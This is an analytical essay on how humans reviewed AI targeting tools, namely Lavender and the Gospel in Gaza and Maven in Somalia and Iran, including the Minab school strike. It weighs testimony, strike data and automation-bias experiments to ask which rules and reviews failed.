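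Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Little is public about which features it used. The usual examples, such as changing phones every few months, come from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, who described such a machine without naming Lavender.

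One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, objected to how the team labelled its training data. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's internal security ministry in the data. A model trained on rescue workers' calls will flag other people who make similar calls. Anyone checking one target at a time would struggle to notice this, because each flagged rescue worker does resemble the training examples.

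The score threshold for targeting people also changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that his superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The best-known figure about Lavender, that it marked 37,000 people, comes from four of the sources and depends on this threshold. B. described 37,000 as the peak and said the number changed all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the program flagged police officers and civil defence staff.

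The officers also describe fixed limits on civilian deaths for each class of target. For a junior militant, the limit was 15 according to one source and 20 according to another, while for some senior commanders the army approved strikes it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. B. said the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made it hard to bomb a man whose whole family was at home, and then rose again. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* reports that from November 2023 Israel halved the number of civilians it could endanger in strikes on low-ranked militants who posed no imminent threat. Halving the number implies that a set limit existed, which supports the officers' account of limits by rank but not their exact figures.

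Staff can use a limit of this kind to decide when to ask someone more senior. During the war against the Islamic State group, the US general Peter Gersten, whom +972 Magazine cites for comparison, needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. But a limit can also replace judgement about everything below it, which is how an officer called A. described the Israeli one. A. said staff could kill up to 20 civilians along with any Hamas fighter without getting special permission or considering how important that fighter was. The rule therefore covered only the civilian-harm side of proportionality.

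David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. He also warned against jumping to conclusions without independent access. If the officers are right, his distinction is too simple, because Lavender could have worked exactly as its engineers intended while their loose labels still affected every score.

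### A sample of several hundred names

At the start of the war, Lavender was an auxiliary tool. About two weeks in, according to the anonymous sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand. They found it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved it for general use and in effect asked officers to treat its output as an order.

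This appears to be the only publicly described test of Lavender as a whole. It was sensible in some respects, since staff drew the sample at random and people checked it before Lavender was widely used. But apart from the usual margin of error, it is unclear what the 90 per cent measured. Members of Hamas's military wing are lawful targets, but people who only work for the Hamas government are not. If the checkers counted a policeman as "affiliated", they marked Lavender correct for identifying a civilian. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the remaining 10 per cent as the people outside its military wing. More than 10 per cent of the people Lavender marked may therefore not have been lawful targets.

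The result also applied to one period and, presumably, one threshold, so it is weak evidence of how accurately the system marked the people added on days when the army lowered the threshold. Palestinians were losing phones and passing them on as they fled, which weakened the link between a phone number and its owner. None of the officers reports a second sample. Taken at face value, the figures imply that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, but the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and B. spoke only of "thousands" of deaths.

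### Twenty seconds for each target

The sources said that after the approval, staff made only one check before bombing a junior target's home. They confirmed that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B., who called himself "a stamp of approval", said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and could tell from a voice whether the target was male.

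Checking that the target was male would have caught some errors. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people marked are wrong and that 20 of them are women. Rejecting the women leaves 80 errors among 980 people, or about 8 per cent. But according to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check would miss all of those.

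Lack of time only partly excuses the brief checks. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which 26 people could do in one working day. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, or roughly three weeks for 100 analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the army's targets division included hundreds of officers and soldiers. They had other work, and building a proper case against one person may take far longer than 20 minutes. Still, the army could have made longer checks if it had accepted a slower campaign.

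Some officers defended the choice. One said a junior militant did not justify an analyst's time. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious point, since a grieving officer with twenty minutes might approve everything anyway, but it is also a reason to test the mechanism more than once.

The Gospel's users described similar pressure. Kochavi said the target-producing machine first used in 2021 generated 100 targets in a day, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year in Gaza. Anonymous sources told +972 Magazine that someone looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Staff worked from a checklist, and one felt they were judged by how many targets they produced. No accuracy figure or review time comparable to Lavender's is public for the Gospel.

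Other checks on individual strikes had also weakened, according to +972 Magazine's account of the Lavender strikes. In earlier wars, staff took time to verify how many people were in a house. Now software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had left. A house of ten in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five. But families tend to leave or stay together, so such a house probably held ten people or none, and more if relatives had taken shelter there. Under a limit of five, the software would clear the strike however many people were inside.

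Officers did not always confirm that the target was still in the building before a strike. One source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), published their own description of the process, last updated on 19 October 2026. They describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to study. They say neither can be the sole basis for a target. A trained analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. The commander must weigh expected civilian harm against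 military advantage for each strike, and the procedures forbid striking by category.

Officers from several professions contribute, and the commander has to take account of the law. The IDF does not specify that a lawyer sees every target. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that, according to officers interviewed by the Guardian, a legal adviser signed off individual targets before the war. A., in contrast, said that the army's international law department gave "sweeping approval" to the high limits on civilian deaths. Lawyers could have taken part on either account, but they would have reviewed individual targets on the first and the limits on civilian deaths on the second.

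Some of the military's statements are hard to reconcile. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), published by the Guardian, the IDF denies using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet in a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that rated people by their likeness to known militants, saying, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." In November 2023 the military also said the Gospel helped "produce targets at a fast pace". The lecture may have been about a different program, and an army may call something a target before an analyst has verified it, but the IDF has not clarified either point.

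The officers' testimony is inconsistent in places. One officer, E., told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. If so, it ended at about the time other sources say the army approved Lavender for general use. Testimony from six people also cannot establish what happened in every targeting room.

Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, have since presented more testimony in a film of the same name, which is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Over three years they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. That is four times as many witnesses as in the original investigation, but Abraham wrote that too, so the film is not entirely independent of it. According to Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, the military replied that some of the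 interviewees were not fully qualified to testify on these matters, and denied that it had ever authorised a strike in which 500 civilians could be killed.

Outside assessments have mostly been critical. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza, including these two, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The introduction to a netzpolitik.org interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), describes an analysis that concluded Lavender violates the law of war. Such work can show that a tool is unfit to choose targets, but not how much analysts relied on it.

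### What would decide between the accounts

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, identifies the crucial question as whether a second line of analysis took place after the software had made its suggestion. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. A directive is weak evidence that tired staff followed it in October 2023. The army's own records would be much better evidence, if it kept them:

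| Record | Expected if the officers are right | Expected if the military is right |
|---|---|---|
| Time an analyst spent in each file | Under a minute for most junior targets | Long enough to read the intelligence |
| Suggestions that analysts rejected | Few, apart from women | Around one in ten or more, if Lavender was wrong that often |
| Contents of the file | A score and a note that the target is male | Evidence from other sources, with the analyst's reasons |
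| Assessment of civilian harm | The same limit for everyone of that rank | Reasoning that differs from strike to strike |
| History of the settings | A threshold that falls when targets run short | No threshold for people, or a recorded reason for each change |

The rejection rate is probably the most useful of these. If a program is wrong one time in ten and analysts reject one suggestion in a thousand, they are missing nearly all of its errors. The military could also publish that rate without exposing any informant or intercepted call. A few totals would resolve much of the uncertainty, though RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* rightly concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims until the IDF opens its systems.

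### Who reviewed the rules?

According to the officers, people changed the rules often. They lowered the threshold when targets ran short, and they raised and lowered the limit on civilian deaths within weeks. Later, American pressure and the need to save bombs helped end the mass strikes on junior militants. The officers' accounts contain no sign that mistakes prompted a change. One officer told Abraham that, because the number of attacks had fallen, he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative to a program that tracked when targets came home. In retrospect, the decision seemed serious to him, and he said such decisions "were not made at high levels".

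The army also stopped collecting much of the evidence it would have needed to correct a rule. In earlier wars it checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. For junior targets it dropped this check to save time, +972 Magazine's sources said, so staff learned only that the building had collapsed, then moved on. They did know that most errors came from phones changing hands. Requiring recent evidence of who was using the phone would have been an obvious correction, but none of the officers mentions such a requirement. "Mistakes were treated statistically," a source said, so the army counted a wrong name as part of an error rate it had already accepted.

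The Gospel points analysts towards objects with "greater potential" of a link to an armed group, and somebody has to decide how much potential is enough. If the military's account is right, analysts catch the bad suggestions, so a bad threshold does less damage, but it still determines where they look. The IDF says that it reviews its intelligence procedure "as needed" and regularly updates and verifies Lavender's data. It does not explain who may change how the tools rank or connect information, or whether the errors that analysts find ever reach the engineers. If analysts regularly rejected suggestions, the IDF would have many corrected examples and could easily show how it had used them.

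Neither account includes a reviewer from outside the military. Intelligence staff reportedly carried out the sample check while their service was under pressure to find more targets, and the lawyers A. mentions belonged to the same army. Ben Daniel argues in an opinion piece that the law of war is applied to one attack at a time and therefore reveals almost nothing about the result when an army produces targets by the thousand. The arithmetic supports him. If a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike applies to 1,000 strikes, whoever set the limit has accepted up to 15,000 deaths, even though the officers who approve the strikes never accept more than 15 at once.

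## What do US strikes in Somalia and Iran show about review at scale?

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran between 28 February and 9 April 2026, according to Central Command figures that Vision of Humanity quotes. That is about 320 a day, a little below Israel's early pace in Gaza. American forces struck about 1,000 of those targets on the first day, when missiles also hit a primary school in the town of Minab.

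Staff used the Maven Smart System. More is public about that program than about its Israeli counterparts, and it has a longer history. US forces were using Maven's image recognition in Somalia by the end of 2017, more than eight years before the war with Iran.

### What Maven does and what people approve

"Maven" refers to both a programme and a product. The Pentagon founded Project Maven, its image-recognition programme, in 2017. Palantir's Maven Smart System is the map-based screen where staff see the labels that Maven's models attach to objects, alongside other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

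In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a model draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program. As CSIS describes the process, no step requires the user to ask how old the intelligence is.

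A possible target may come from a model that has just detected it in video, or from a database in which an analyst recorded, perhaps years ago, what a building was. The database record works much like a targeting rule, because everyone who uses it later will treat the building as the analyst described it. The evidence from Somalia is about image recognition, while the problem in Minab seems to have started with a database record.

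The best public measure of Maven's efficiency comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Much of the work the software saves is drudgery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts, which is still three times the size of the newer cell. A large, slow staff also had more chances to notice a mistake.

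CSIS says that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and headcount. The public figures on accuracy are older and less favourable. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The software has improved since then. The figures also don't show whether Maven mostly missed tanks or mistook lorries for tanks, and the second kind of error could lead to a strike on the people in the lorries.

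The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so roughly four in five had started within the previous sixteen months.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used its records to look at early military AI there. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, so the study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published it jointly, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the main figures, to which the last row here adds a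 simple division:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for about 19.

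Even that increase in harm per strike is uncertain. If the fractions stand for about 9 strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four.

A bigger difficulty is that the rules also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Looser rules would probably bring more strikes and more deaths with or without image recognition. The near-certainty requirement was itself a targeting rule, written in plain words, and dropping it may well have done more harm than any model did.

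The two causes are hard to separate because of their timing. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so they applied during the last part of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. There is also no comparison group, such as a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was absent.

The strike counts also have problems. Forever Wars' *The Largest and Bloodiest U.S. Battlefield in 2025?* (2025) gives 47 US strikes in 2018 and 63 in 2019, a total of 110, while Airwars counts 153 for almost the same two years. Part of the gap probably comes from strikes that the United States has not acknowledged. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* raises the concern that Airwars was attributing other forces' strikes to the United States in its 2023 data. Airwars agrees in *US Forces in Somalia*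 that attribution is getting harder. It also explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the people doing the counting changed partway through the study's later period.

A much better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not know. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson says there is "no way of knowing" whether AI played a part in specific strikes. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, replies in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know. Reviewers also need a record of when staff used a rule, because without one they cannot compare the rule's results with anything.

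Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which matters because Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. But because of the same weaknesses, the evidence can't show that Maven increased harm either. The totals are consistent with Maven having saved lives, if the looser rules would have led to 100 deaths without it.

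A strike in Syria shows more about how the software can go wrong. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

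Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of its detection accuracy would count the case as a success. But somebody still had to determine whether the people inside were fighters in the middle of a raid, when the commander had no extra time to consider another object.

Manson also reports that the first Maven models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, since Maven's developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Manson writes that in Somalia "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" as in better-known wars, which describes the risk to the programme rather than to Somali civilians.

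Even this rough comparison will be hard for outsiders to repeat. According to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 1 December, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm last year.

### The school in Minab

Some facts about the Minab school strike are fairly well established. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in southern Iran. Verified video shows a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US forces use, hitting the naval base beside the school, according to Ground News' *Initial Pentagon findings suggest ‘targeting mistake’ led to U.S. missile strike*. In March the US military opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault,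 an official told Michigan Public (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

Reported death tolls differ. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT.

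How the school became a target is much less certain. Nearly all of the public account comes from anonymous officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released.

The building had reportedly once been part of a complex belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Ground News says the fence separating it from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of intelligence and technology"; Kalinin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that American military intelligence kept classifying the site as a Guard facility, even though satellite pictures had shown the new walls and entrances for almost ten years and the building was openly in use as a school.

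In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database, which planners used to choose targets. Nobody ever entered the information there. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the old target database, MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, an agency spokesperson pointed to its analysts' thorough work, according to The Decoder.

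In WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, a person familiar with the preliminary finding says Central Command relied on coordinates based on the agency's outdated data for the strike. Ground News adds that nobody checked the data against current imagery.

Senior commanders may also have received a late warning. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) reports that they bypassed database alerts that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story, but it attributes the claim to CNN.

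### What it takes to revalidate a target

Targeting staff are supposed to keep checking old entries, so this one should have come up for revalidation several times in ten years. If it did, the reviewers cannot have looked closely at a recent picture.

An invented example shows how an entry can pass every check and still be wrong. An analyst lists a building as a barracks in 2012. Colleagues renew the entry in 2016, 2019 and 2023, each time confirming only that the paperwork is in order. Each renewal makes the entry seem more reliable without adding any information about the building. The screen now displays "last validated 2023", so a rule that rejects entries not validated in the past five years would allow a strike in 2026, although nobody has looked at the building since 2012.

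An age limit therefore has to run from the latest observation of the place, not the latest signature. Each revalidation should also name the picture or report that supports it. This takes longer, and staff will probably want to do it only for sites where a mistake would be especially bad. A building that shares a wall with a school would be near the top of any such list, if staff knew the school was there.

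### Was the software to blame?

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a common human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to a probable intelligence error in the target list. Much early suspicion fell on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which worked with the Maven Smart System, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role.

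The dates support the officials. According to the published account, the fence was up by 2016 and the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, so the mistake in the record is older than the programme. Palantir says it is not responsible for the source data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

Still, a program can contribute to a bad strike without having created the original error. According to Kalinin's summary, some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to pick out stale or contradictory intelligence by itself. This is an odd form of automation bias, which usually means trusting a machine's answer too much. Here, people relied on the machine to perform a check that, as far as anyone has shown, nobody had designed it to perform. Palantir's denial is compatible with this account and helps to explain it, since the company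 thought the military was responsible for checking the data, while some people in the military expected Maven to do it.

The software may also have raised the site's priority. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Pentagon has not confirmed this, and "recommended" could mean anything from ranking the site first to displaying an entry that was already on the list.

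David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person presumably saw the same record the software had and would have needed another source of information to reject it.

The argument that the institution, not the AI, was at fault seems mostly correct. The institution kept the record, left the analyst's note where planners would not see it, and decided what its staff learned about Maven's limits. This is no reassurance about the software, because the same institution is extending it to the whole force. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, the deputy defence secretary made the Maven Smart System a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

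### Which rule failed?

The reports point to a rule about how old data may be, a rule about how warnings reach the target list, and the review that should have caught the faults in both:

| What should have worked | What reportedly happened | What would probably have saved the school |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the age of data | The database warned that records were old, and commanders could proceed anyway | A block on the strike until somebody looked at a recent picture |
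| A route from an analyst's doubt to the target list | The 2019 note stayed in a separate system | A duty to answer every such note before anyone used the entry |
| A review of both rules | No sign that anyone tested either | A check on whether warnings were changing entries |

The age limit is the simplest to fix. If CNN's account is right, the force already had something like a rule on stale data, but it was only advisory. People tend to ignore warnings that appear too often, and this one might have appeared on hundreds of targets if most of the records on Iran were years old. A binding rule would have forced someone to choose openly between delaying the strikes and finding the analysts to refresh the records, though commanders would have disliked both options.

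The lost note is more troubling, because an age limit only flags records that may be wrong, whereas here somebody knew the record was wrong. American testers and pilots also knew about Patriot's faults before 2003.

The missing review seems the most serious failure, since a review would have exposed the other two with little effort. A reviewer could have taken twenty notes from the separate system and looked up the same twenty sites in the main database. Because the two systems were not connected, most of the entries would have been unchanged, and the reviewer would have known within an afternoon that analysts' corrections were not reaching the database. The reviewer could have run this test without suspecting anything about Minab. Hindsight makes the 2019 note look more prominent than it was, since it must have been one of a great many. But no commander could be expected to remember one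 note among so many, which is a reason to test whether such notes reach the main database.

The fault also applied to every strike that relied on the same database. If 1 per cent of the entries behind the first day's 1,000 targets were as badly out of date, about ten of those strikes hit something other than what the planners thought. The true percentage is unknown, and the Pentagon has not said whether anyone has measured it.

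Critics at a September hearing in Washington blamed speed, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). An Airwars analysis quoted by Newswav found that the United States and Israel said they hit more targets in the first 100 hours of their campaign than the American-led coalition hit in its first six months against the Islamic State group. After three weeks, the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026).

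But speed explains the error at Minab less well than it would explain an error about a target that appeared during a battle, because the building was fixed and its record had been wrong for about ten years. Two analysts spending twenty minutes on each site could have checked 1,000 fixed sites against recent pictures in about a month before the war. Speed did harm because it meant that so many old records were used at once, and staff had not kept them up to date in peacetime.

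### Ten reviewers become one

According to Kalinin's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on the team checked the Minab site before the strike.

Even the full team might not have saved the school. On a day with 1,000 targets, one person working for eight hours has about 29 seconds for each, and ten people dividing the targets have less than five minutes for each. Neither is long enough to study a building properly. If the team's task was to examine every target, it was already impossible before the cuts.

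Ten people could have done much more by reviewing the rules. Over a few weeks they could have compared the target list with public maps of schools and clinics, or followed a sample of analysts' notes to see where they ended up. One person can do some of this, but has to stop whenever a commander wants advice on a particular strike, and has less standing to tell a headquarters at war that its database is unreliable. The cuts therefore probably did the most damage to reviewing the rules, which had the best chance of finding this error.

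### What Central Command changed

By September 2026, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's report. The program can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff now use more public information about civilian activity near targets and follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

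These changes address the right problem, and a rough calculation suggests they could save analysts time. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 planned targets are civilian sites, and that the software flags 9 of them and 5 per cent of the other targets. Analysts would then have about 59 targets to examine, which would take about 20 hours at twenty minutes each, instead of 333 hours for the whole list. The software would still miss one civilian site, so staff should also check a sample of the unflagged targets.

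Some old weaknesses remain. Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a person has to follow up on each flag and get the record changed. If nobody does, the next planner will see the same wrong entry, perhaps in a different program. The published summary also does not specify whether a flag stops a strike or only appears on the screen. If commanders did bypass warnings in February, adding more will achieve little unless somebody has to resolve them before a strike.

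The changes might strengthen the habit that contributed to the strike. Staff who wrongly expected Maven to catch stale intelligence in February now have a version that sometimes does. The better it works, the less reason they will see to check the intelligence themselves. The public accounts don't include how often it fails. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that bad intelligence could lead to more deadly errors.

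### What Congress has asked

In March, House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. The inquiry should be able to answer that, but it has moved slowly. The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, and lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April, Egypt Independent reports. On 19 May, Cooper said the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress were still asking for the findings on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

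An official quoted by KEYT said the delay was due to the need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is plausible given the record's history. The Navy also took almost a year to publish its investigation of the USS Gettysburg. But according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

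The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, and it does not appear to have released them since. Central Command has changed its procedures based on what it learned. Other commands and allied forces use the same software, and without the findings they cannot easily tell whether their own analysts' notes are reaching their target lists.

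## When can human reviewers find and correct a bad rule?

Central Command's staff now have to check warnings from a program that some of them trusted too much in February. Psychologists have tested how well people do this. In the usual experiment, a participant judges a case, receives advice from a machine and may then change the answer. Researchers look for automation bias and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In some experiments participants deferred heavily to the machine, and in others its advice had no measurable influence. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether participants could check the answer themselves.

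### Experiments on checking one answer

The most worrying results come from a simulated drone war in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol that marked enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants tried to remember the symbol, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

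When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people). In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before they heard the robot to 53.8 per cent when it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and the instructions had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, but they could not look at the symbol again. The participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues warn that the task does not resemble real targeting.

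In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion, which could be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew a little and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so some of the extra switching among people who knew a little may have been justified.

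In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials with wrong advice, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for differences between the groups.

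Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the gap. But they surveyed the two groups three years apart, and the cadets got 77 per cent of practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the public. People who do little better than chance have good reason to take advice. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot separate the effect of training from the other differences between West Point cadets and the public.

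The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is harder to trust, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if the count included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, many of the trials counted as rejections were ones in which the person already agreed with the advice.

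Two other military studies found no automation bias. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian trainee officers whether to shoot people who appeared in short video clips. Some clips carried labels like those Athena AI displays, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect. In one set of clips, the trainees made far more wrong decisions when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not noticeably reduce the errors about the camera. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore all of them. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) limit the finding to fairly simple situations in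 which people trust what they see for themselves.

In the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. It also reports that giving participants more detail closed the gap.

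This is good evidence that soldiers do not always defer to a computer, but it does not show how well they catch its mistakes. For example, if soldiers hypothetically approved 85 per cent of human recommendations and 80 per cent of the software's, they would be less willing to accept the software's recommendations but might still approve most of its errors. Closing that gap would not obviously be an improvement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong.

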